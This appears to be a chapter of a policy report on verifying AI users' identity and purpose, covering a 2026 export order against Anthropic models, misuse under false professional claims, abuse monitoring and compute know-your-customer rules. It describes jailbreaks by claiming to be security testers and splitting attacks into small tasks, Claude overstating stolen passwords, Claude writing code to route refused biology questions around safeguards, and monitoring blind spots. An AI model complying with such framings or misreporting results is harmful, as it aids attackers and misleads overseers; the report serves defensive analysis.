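Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers two narrower controls. The first would cover only the weights, which are the clearest example of controlled technology. It wouldn't affect ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, but it would affect Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including researchers the company needed to fix the problem. The second would cover dangerous answers, such as information needed to build attack software. It would have matched the government's worry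 much better, because it would depend on what the model wrote.

### Why Anthropic could not sort its users

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The company later explained that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The evidence an AI company usually has about a customer indicates something other than nationality, as these invented cases show.

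| Evidence | Foreign person it would let in | Permitted person it would shut out |
|---|---|---|
| US internet address | An Indian engineer on a work visa in Seattle | A New Yorker whose office network connects through London |
| US payment card | A Brazilian student with an American bank account | A green card holder in Texas who pays with a Mexican card |
| US driver's license | The same engineer, after passing a driving test | An American who doesn't drive |
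| US passport | Almost nobody, unless it is forged or borrowed | A green card holder, or an American who never travels |

Anthropic could have asked users to state their nationality, but that would have stopped only foreign nationals who answered honestly. Its existing identity check covered few accounts, and it accepts a driver's license, which doesn't prove citizenship.

Users' nationality was even harder to check when the customer was a business. A company might build Fable into a coding tool and send every employee's requests through one account. Anthropic would see that the company was registered in Delaware, but not whether the person typing was an American in Ohio or a contractor in Poland. If the company sold its own software, that person might be one of its customers instead of an employee.

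Partial compliance carried legal risk. Suppose Anthropic had blocked every foreign address and payment card, and 1 in 20 of the remaining 20 million users was a foreign person. A million people would still have had access that the order prohibited. Cutting off everyone blocked all the users the order allowed, but it was the only option that reliably avoided penalties.

The shutdown lasted more than two weeks and affected people the order did not bar as well as those it did. Legion LegalTech, a US company with staff in Canada, sued the government on June 23 and asked the court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argued that the order, which was meant to stop cyberattacks, had hurt the people who defend against them.

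### How access returned

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter from Lutnick, dated June 26, which dropped the license requirement for a list of organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. A German engineer at a listed organization could therefore use Mythos again, while an American with an ordinary Claude account still couldn't use Fable.

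The government had in effect replaced the nationality test with an allowlist of organizations. This was practical for Mythos because it had few users and Anthropic already knew which organizations they worked for. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

Fable's return depended more on changing the model's behavior. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable worldwide on July 1. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos for other organizations, including some abroad.

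The classifier may not have been the only reason. Lutnick's public statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers only to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Anthropic had also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to report serious jailbreaks quickly.

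The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would handle others. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, the Center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has summarized their view fairly, it also supports the company's claim that the original safeguards were good enough.

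The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more. On a service with 50 million harmless coding requests a day, flagging one more in every thousand would interrupt 50,000 of them.

Anthropic has since proposed a common way to rate jailbreaks, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to find. None of the scores depends on the user's nationality. Under a standard like this, the dispute in June would have been mainly about the first score, which outside experts could test by giving the same tasks to other models.

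### What companies have to prepare for

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies that use Claude to list every internal tool, automated agent and outside service that might send requests to the restricted models. Some software automatically switches to the newest model, so a company could have been using Fable without anyone choosing it. The law firm also suggests identifying which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates have access, preparing to block or reroute their requests, and recording when access stopped and which model replaced the restricted one.

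An employer can identify foreign nationals better than Anthropic can, because US employers already check each new hire's right to work. But it would need to connect those personnel records to its software, so that a coding assistant could select a model based on an engineer's immigration status. That would be a lot of work with sensitive data for an order that lasted 18 days. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) also recommends contingency plans for losing a model suddenly, which would help in an ordinary outage too.

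HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic's privacy policy now says the company may collect citizenship and nationality data, and presumes that the order was the reason. That is uncertain, because Anthropic published the policy on June 8, four days before the order, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* also explains that the policy covers only consumer accounts, so it doesn't help identify foreign nationals among business customers' employees.

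No public rule since then appears to require AI companies to verify their users' nationality. In early August, the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for the most capable models, but it was still unpublished in October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on releasing such models, and that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the models' spread.

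The bureau did adopt a rule on remote access in November, but it covers computing chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centers need a license for advanced chips if they supply significant computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in China or certain other countries. A data center can look for the location of these headquarters in company records, without asking the nationality of each customer's engineers.

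## Misuse behind false professional identities

A provider could ask to see official documents that show a user's nationality, but no such documents show a user's purpose. People who want help with something suspicious often explain it by naming a profession. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers had been using Claude to break into other organizations' computers after telling it that they worked for cybersecurity firms.

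### Hackers who said they were testers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

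The hackers chose the targets. Their software then divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked like routine technical work. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, so the hackers also told Claude it was helping with defensive testing.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based this estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests but didn't publish the calculation. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing and testing an exploit, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also decided when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. Claude slowed the hackers down by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presenting public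 information as important discoveries.

The hackers' story got them past Claude's refusals, but Anthropic's detection systems eventually flagged the sustained activity. At its peak, the campaign made several requests per second, far more than a person could type. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. Anthropic didn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long it went unnoticed.

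An ordinary coding agent also works faster than a person, so a high request rate doesn't prove an attack. Counting suspicious techniques wouldn't have singled out the espionage group either. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared the group with other accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. The group used 30 techniques from a standard catalog, against a median of 16, but several accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk used more than 30. The group stood out because its software let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence with little human help.

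Security researchers outside Anthropic criticized the report because it lists no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file names that other organizations could look for in their own records. Without them, outsiders have little way to check who was responsible or how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic also sells AI to security teams, and its report advises them to use more of it. Anthropic has since published indicators for many of the cases in its September 2026 threat report. One of those cases involved Russian spies who attacked hotel guests through the Wi-Fi, a method Microsoft had already described in July.

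### What a claim in a prompt is worth

A claim made inside a conversation is the weakest kind of declared identity. A crawler sends its user agent in a fixed place with every request, so a site can count the requests made under that name and compare their IP addresses with the operator's list. By contrast, a user can write "I work for a security firm" anywhere in a prompt, and the model can't check the claim by calling a client or inspecting a contract. If the model refuses, the user can open a new conversation and claim to be a professor.

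A claim of professional authorization is evidence of honesty only if honest people are more likely than attackers to make it. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with an exploit, and 10 of them are attackers. Nine of the attackers say they have authorization, because they expect to need an excuse. Only 40% of the 990 honest people, or 396, think to mention it. Of the 405 people who make the claim, 2.2% are attackers, compared with 1% of the whole group. A model that became more helpful in response to the claim would favor the riskier group. The real proportions are unknown, but attackers have more reason to find out which claims work.

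A model still can't ignore everything users say about themselves, because a nurse and a patient may need different explanations of the same drug. The problem arises when a claim gets a user help that the model would otherwise refuse. Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5.1 with Opus 5 showed that models differ in how easily this happens. A provider can avoid relying on the model's judgment by giving the extra help only to vetted accounts.

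People other than hackers also claim false professional identities. In September, Anthropic described a user in China who claimed to be a US defense manufacturer while drafting plans for a torpedo defense system. In another case, a Turkish technology company presented its product as a tool against disinformation, although it ran about a thousand fake social media accounts aimed mainly at Malaysia. When Claude refused some of the work, the user negotiated milder wording and continued.

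Some users reveal their real identities. Staff at three Iranian propaganda institutions opened Claude accounts using VPNs and foreign phone numbers, then repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. Anthropic checked these statements against public sources and the institutional branding on the staff's documents. Even before that check, the statements were more credible than a hacker's claim to be a tester, because they could only put the staff's access at risk.

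### A research center and seven journalists

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines". The operators invented professional identities to deceive employees, editors and readers, and this deception didn't depend on ChatGPT treating the identities as real.

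The Russian operators ran a front organization called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It hired local people, who apparently did real research without knowing they worked for Russians. They produced much of what the center published, so a reader who checked whether its researchers existed would have found real people. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that the operators appear to have controlled the center through an invented woman named Mia Clark.

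The operation's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, though some of its work seemed intended to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

According to Bot Mutiny, the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for an unidentified superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them use its models to create campaign material. A classifier that detected only propaganda would therefore have missed much of their activity. The progress reports were more revealing because they described the front organization and what the operators thought they had achieved.

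The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve their articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under the seven names in roughly a dozen publications. A real freelancer might ask for the same help, so it would be hard to detect the deception from the requests alone. Each published article made the next pitch more convincing, because the invented journalist now had work to show. An editor could have asked for a video call, but a small publication that receives many pitches may not bother.

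OpenAI put the Russian operation in the fifth of six categories on a scale of how far such campaigns spread, and it had never before disrupted one in that category. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that stories placed in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than posts from fake social media accounts. One outlet that published the Iranian articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though that doesn't show how many people read the articles. The social media comments the Iranian operators generated drew few likes or replies.

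Another Russian operation that OpenAI exposed claimed false ties to real experts. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, a website called the International Burke Institute listed at least three of the council's current and former experts as affiliates, though none of them had heard of it. An email to any of the three would have shown that the claim was false, whereas the Social Research Center's employees would have truthfully confirmed that they worked there.

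OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia, but the Russian operators connected through VPNs, as did the Iranians. As with the resale of Claude in China, a location rule didn't stop people who tried to get around it.

### Reading the records afterwards

Abuse monitoring reviews stored conversations later, so it can take more time and consider more evidence than a real-time classifier. The provider can notice that a user who asked for a harmless network scan on Monday was sorting stolen passwords by Thursday.

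A provider can't read every record, so it has to choose which ones to examine. It can start with conversations flagged by a classifier, user complaints or a random sample. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes both automated detection and user reports for the services it covers. Random sampling works best against heavy users. If a provider examines one conversation in 1,000, an account with 5,000 conversations has a 99% chance of appearing in the sample at least once, while an account with ten has a 1% chance.

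A language model can summarize what an account has been doing, so that an investigator reads a page instead of 5,000 conversations. Guru and colleagues used such summaries to assign risk scores to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Each score combined the user's threat profile, the extent of the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm.

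Anthropic's risk score adds its parts together instead of multiplying them, so getting help with a dangerous attack tool still raises a user's score when the user lies about their purpose. Multiplying would give zero to a user who seemed to have no bad intentions, even if they had received that help. The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

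Summaries also let analysts compare conversations across accounts. In 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a system in which a model summarizes conversations, groups similar ones and labels each group. An analyst can see, without reading each one, that hundreds of conversations concern the same unusual task. Anthropic reported that Clio had exposed a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search results. The accounts used similar prompts, and no single conversation had broken the rules.

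Investigators then look for links between accounts, as they do with distillation campaigns. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Evidence of links can also come from outside the provider's service. On September 11, 2025, a network of supposedly independent news sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic found that about 70 sites shared the same hosting setup and traced them to a single Claude account, held by a French advertising agency.

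Links between accounts can also implicate accounts that have done nothing harmful. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for attack drones, but the group had used eight of them only for ordinary work. Banning all nine is reasonable if the same people control them, but if the only link is a shared office network, a ban could punish someone who works in the same building.

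A person should review the evidence before a serious ban, and even then the decision can be hard. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 biology research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have helped someone make a weapon.

Some investigations start with a tip. A group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner helped Anthropic find a propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI about a banned user who kept returning led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics.

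### Where monitoring is blind

Monitoring depends on stored conversations, but some customers pay for zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts and answers. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want this. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application described civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute.

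Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform hid the scientists' conversations by sending them through a service with zero data retention. Anthropic could observe the platform's developers more easily because they used Claude for their own programming through other accounts that it could monitor.

The scientists really were virologists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. Proof of their profession would therefore not have settled whether to help them. The military institute's involvement was also evidence about identity, and it made Anthropic more suspicious of the request.

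Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the operator regained access within days, and the scientists kept using Claude through partners with zero data retention. The developer also changed the software to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developer had described the job as fixing excessive refusals.

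A provider also can't monitor an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computers. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system for the country's intelligence service that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the finished system runs on local models in Mali, so the ban stopped further design work but not the surveillance.

Splitting a job into innocent-looking pieces helps a user evade monitoring as well as classifiers. An Iranian user who was developing malware made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. Its safeguards worked less consistently when the user spread the job over smaller sessions. A monitor can put the pieces back together if they all come from one account, but this is much harder if the user divides them between several accounts or sends some to another company.

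Some people who misuse AI never have to reveal their purpose in any conversation. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that promised human matches. At least 25,000 real users talked to them over two weeks in April. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and nothing in an individual chat showed that the studio was deceiving users and charging them for messages.

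Stolen accounts cause a different problem, because the monitored activity mixes an honest customer's use with a thief's. One French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties, news organizations and think tanks for a month using stolen API keys, the codes that let software use an account. The hacker's software rotated among the keys so that the attacks blended in with the key owners' normal traffic, and those owners could have passed every identity check Anthropic had.

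### Bans, appeals and missing figures

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives totals for bans and appeals in the first half of 2026, which the table compares with those for the previous six months. Anthropic published the number of bans for that period, and No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost their accounts, cites the company's figures for appeals.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
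|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the two periods. Earlier totals were also far lower. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 in the first half of 2025. The success rate of appeals roughly tripled, so Anthropic may have been making more mistakes as it banned more people. It may also have reviewed appeals more generously.

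The 42,000 overturned bans don't give the false-positive rate, because most banned users never appealed, and some of them may have been innocent people who gave up or opened another account. If the users who didn't appeal were innocent at the same rate that appeals succeeded, about 1.2 million of the bans would have been wrong. The true number is probably much lower, because someone running thousands of disposable accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. Some of the overturned bans may also have been correct, since a persuasive reseller might win an appeal.

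The 11.4 million total also combines bans for conduct with bans for location, since Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists both as grounds for a ban. The total could therefore include both a spy and a student in an unsupported country who used Claude for homework. Anthropic doesn't publish a breakdown by reason, so outsiders can't tell how many of the bans followed harmful behavior.

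Anthropic made 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse material to the US clearinghouse for such cases in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching uploads against a list of known files, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material. Matching works well here because people keep sharing the same files, whereas a spy's prompts are unlikely to match a list of old ones.

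Anthropic's totals for other kinds of misuse don't include how many accounts its systems flagged or how many of those a reviewer cleared. Outsiders could use those two numbers to estimate the precision of the flags. The company also doesn't say how many banned users came back under new names, as the operator of the biology platform did.

The time between the first misuse and the ban is also missing, and individual cases give only a rough idea of it. Criminals used one stolen API key for about three weeks. A researcher in an unsupported country exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. The invented Iranian journalists published from July 2025 to October 2026, but those dates don't show when the operators began using ChatGPT. Some attacks take much less time. In one case that Anthropic investigated, an intruder went from a single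 stolen access code to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

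## Knowing the customers of cloud computing providers

An AI company can ban a customer from its own models, but it can't stop someone from training a new model, or running an open-weight one, on rented chips. The company renting out the chips could refuse to serve that person. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and many developers rent them from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require these providers to identify their largest AI customers.

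The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud. A House bill from July 2023 would have banned this. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban because they expected Chinese customers to find other suppliers. They also thought rentals were easier to control than sales, since a provider can cut off a customer at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip.

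### A bank's check for large customers

Egan and Heim based their scheme on banks' know-your-customer rules. A cloud provider would collect a company's registration papers and the names of its directors. It would also record the birth date, nationality and home address of anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. It would check these details against public registries and sanctions lists, then ask what the computing power was for.

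The provider would then watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose, and report to the government any customers who matched a high-risk profile. Warning signs might include unclear funding, large data transfers to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need. Egan and Heim add that checking that a customer is a real legal entity could stop an AI program that tried to rent computing power for itself.

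The checks would apply only to customers who used about as much computing power as it took to train a leading model of the time, such as GPT-4. GPT-4's training took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, by outside estimates. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour, so the threshold would be about 5.6 million chip-hours. Providers already count chip-hours for billing.

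Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer with 4,000 H100s would reach the first warning after about 29 days and the second after about 46. The provider would have to finish its checks before the customer reached the threshold, around day 58, or cut the customer off.

Few customers were likely to approach the threshold by accident. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, and Egan and Heim expected most customers to use either far less computing power than the threshold or far more. But the threshold would need regular revision. Chips have become faster since 2023, so more companies can now reach it, and better training methods could let someone build a dangerous model without reaching it. Egan and Heim also accept that the scheme would miss small specialized models, including some that could help design chemical weapons.

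Banking also shows how such rules can fail. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers began splitting large sums into smaller ones. Regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules for more than a decade, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

### The US rules

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a much broader identity check. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require US companies that rent out computing infrastructure, whether for AI or for an ordinary website, to verify the identity of every foreign customer. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the details they would collect include a name, address, email, phone number, card number and IP address. Providers would also have to report certain transactions involving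 the training of large AI models.

Steptoe, another law firm, noted that the proposal created no immediate duties. The department doesn't appear to have issued a final version. Part of the proposal implemented an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the identity checks were based on an earlier order that Trump issued in his first term.

The department then tried to control the chips and models themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. According to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025), the department also expected cloud providers under the rule to ask some customers whether they planned to export the models they trained. The department never enforced the rule. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that officials withdrew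 a draft of another worldwide rule in March 2026.

A narrower rule from January 2026 covers some chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026). It requires the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using them remotely. The exporter must also list remote users who are from China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent company is based there.

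None of this stopped a data center in Malaysia from renting chips to a company in Beijing. The department did not consider remote use of cloud software an export, and that position also covered rented computing power (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The remote-access rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows that exemption.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data center needs a license if the data center provides significant computing power to companies from China, Macau, or other countries under a US arms embargo. If a data center takes on such customers later, its operator needs the license. Data centers that already had such customers must get a license by February 17, 2027 or face future export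 restrictions.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 15,840 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Even at full speed, that many chips would take about ten months to reach the GPT-4 threshold in the earlier example. The new limit applies to much smaller customers than Egan and Heim had in mind, and on the first day, because it measures capacity instead of accumulated use.

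| | Whom a provider must identify | What it must know |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme, 2023 | Customers near the computing power used to train a leading model | Owners, directors, purpose, total use |
| Proposed rule, January 2024 | All foreign customers of US infrastructure providers | Name, contact and payment details, IP address, some large AI training |
| Rule on sales to China, January 2026 | Remote users of the exported chips | Location, parent company, whether they are authorized |
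| Rule on remote access, November 2026 | Companies tied to China and other listed places that receive significant computing power | Headquarters, ultimate parent, direct and indirect ownership |

A data center operator can't avoid the November rule by not asking about its customers. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately disregards the facts. An operator that rents 2,000 chips to a month-old company with no website or staff would have trouble claiming ignorance.

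### Finding the customer behind the customer

A Chinese company can rent servers through a subsidiary abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia carrying 60 hard drives of training data. They went to a data center where their employer was renting about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. The employer had first signed the contract through a subsidiary in Singapore. When suppliers began checking customers more closely, it set up a Malaysian company that had three local directors and was owned by an offshore shell company.

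A provider that checked the Malaysian company's registration would have found a genuine company with real directors. The provider would also have had to trace the owner of the offshore company, which may be impossible if the country where it is registered keeps ownership secret. Monitoring for large data transfers to China would have missed the data carried in suitcases.

Intermediaries can also separate the data center from the user. In November 2025, the same newspaper traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to Indosat, an Indonesian phone company that was providing them to INF Tech, a Shanghai startup. The chips had come from a US server maker partly owned by a Chinese company under US sanctions. The arrangement appears to have been legal at the time, but one of that size would now be several times over the limit for a license.

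The rules have gradually extended to more of these relationships. Guidance from May 2026 confirmed that licensing rules for advanced chips cover subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, 2026). A separate rule from September 2025 extended several US blacklists to any company that listed parties owned 50% or more, alone or together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”* (2025). The government suspended that rule in November 2025 as part of a trade deal. According to Squire Patton Boggs, the suspension ends on November 9, 2026.

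Companies can evade any fixed ownership threshold by staying just below it. A blacklisted company could cut its stake to 49% and keep control through a contract or a loyal partner. A headquarters test has a similar weakness, since a company might move its head office to Singapore and leave most of its engineers in Beijing. The bureau's demand that data centers investigate direct and indirect control should help, but control is harder to establish than an ownership percentage.

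The 2024 proposal would have barred US providers from working with foreign resellers that didn't run their own identity checks. According to JD Supra, a provider would have had to give the government a copy of a reseller's procedures within ten days of a request. The November rule covers indirect access, so a data center has to consider whom its customers serve. A data center that rents to a cloud startup may know only the startup's name, and not that of an app developer renting from the startup.

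A customer can also split its order among providers. Suppose a Chinese lab rents 7,000 H100s, 700 from each of ten unrelated data centers. Each data center supplies only about 11 million units, just under the limit. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts "linked" data centers together if they share resources and work as a unified whole. Ten data centers run by competing companies probably don't qualify, and none of those companies would know about the lab's other nine rentals.

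Splitting work across distant sites is less useful for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly over slow connections. It works much better for answering users' questions, since each site can run its own copy of a finished model. It also suits a lab that wants to run many small experiments.

Providers could look for split orders by comparing customer lists, though US competition law may limit what they can share. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both lists without revealing the others. But it finds only matches, so it would miss a lab that used ten different shell companies unless the providers also compared owners, payment details or other links.

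### Recognizing a training run from outside

Workload classification uses observed behavior instead. A provider tries to tell what kind of job a customer is running without reading the customer's code or data. It already knows from the customer's order how many chips the customer has, for how long, and how they are connected. It can also measure power use and the amount of network traffic. Some cloud services encrypt a customer's work so that the provider can't read it, but the provider can still observe these signals.

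The table gives typical patterns, which vary with the model and the software.

| Signal | Training a large model | Answering users' requests | Possible disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and duration | Thousands together for weeks | Number changes with demand | Smaller orders under several names |
| Traffic between chips | Heavy and regular, as chips exchange results after each step | Mostly within small groups | Dummy traffic, or less frequent exchanges |
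| Traffic with the internet | Little after the data has arrived | Constant requests and answers | Simulated users |
| Power | Rises and falls across the whole cluster at once | Follows the time of day | Pointless calculations during pauses |

Egan and Heim thought these signals could justify asking a customer further questions, and they proposed using network traffic to distinguish training models from running finished ones. They left the testing to later research and gave no error rates. High accuracy on a university's cluster, where users have no reason to hide what they are doing, would not show how well a classifier works against a customer trying to fool it.

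Some jobs are hard to classify even when the customer is not hiding anything. A weather simulation, like AI training, keeps thousands of chips busy in regular steps. AI training has also become more varied, because developers now often have a model write millions of answers and then train it on the best ones. The first part looks much like serving users, so a provider that saw it might conclude that the customer was running a chatbot.

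Cloud computing providers can handle false alarms more easily than chatbot services can because they have fewer customers. Suppose a provider has 2,000 large rentals, 10 of which are undeclared training runs. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others would produce 9 correct flags and about 100 false ones. Only 8% of the flags would be correct, but a small team could contact every flagged customer within a few weeks. The provider would also have time to act, since a large training run takes weeks and is of little use if it stops halfway.

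A customer who disguises a training run with dummy traffic and pointless calculations has to pay for the extra computing. If these added 20% to the chip-hours for a $50 million run, the customer would pay another $10 million. A government might be more willing to pay that than a startup. A customer could also lie about the purpose, for example by calling a large training run a climate model. Egan and Heim mention "proof of training", which could let customers show what they had used their chips for without giving the provider their data, but such methods were still at an early stage.

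The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses videos or products for each user, so whether it applies depends partly on a job's purpose. A Chinese social media company could rent thousands of chips to improve its recommendations and then use some of them to train a chatbot. Both jobs can involve training large neural networks on the same chips, so a data center might have little evidence of a job's purpose except the customer's word.

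### Testing where a chip is

A chip's location is easier to test than a job's purpose. A buyer might declare that its chips are in Malaysia and then ship them to China. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have reached China. That would be roughly a million H100s at about 1.5 kilowatts each, including server and cooling.

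To check a location, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number prevents the owner from recording an answer in advance. The server measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second and have to go both ways, so

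maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip takes 10 milliseconds to reply to a server, it is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A chip in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, might answer a server in Singapore in 2 milliseconds, which puts it within 200 kilometers. If someone moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply but can't make it seem closer.

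A slow reply doesn't show that anyone moved the chip. Cables rarely run in a straight line, and busy routers add delay, so a chip 300 kilometers away might take 15 milliseconds to answer. The formula would then give a maximum distance of 1,500 kilometers. More servers near large data centers would reduce this problem. A cautious checker would also account for radio links, whose signals travel at nearly 300,000 kilometers per second, so a 10-millisecond reply could come from up to 1,500 kilometers away instead of 1,000.

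A smuggler who extracted the chip's private key could use another machine in Johor to respond in the chip's place. One who couldn't extract the key might disconnect the chip from the internet. But a chip that doesn't respond could also be broken or in storage, and an inspector would have to visit to find out.

Location checks help against smuggling, but even a perfect one wouldn't show who was using the chip. The servers that the Chinese engineers used in Malaysia would have passed, because they were where the data center said they were. Customer checks are therefore needed to guard against remote use.

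### What Congress is considering

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: inspections, company statements and location signals. A company statement would only declare a location, so the bill's effect depends heavily on which option the Commerce Department chooses.

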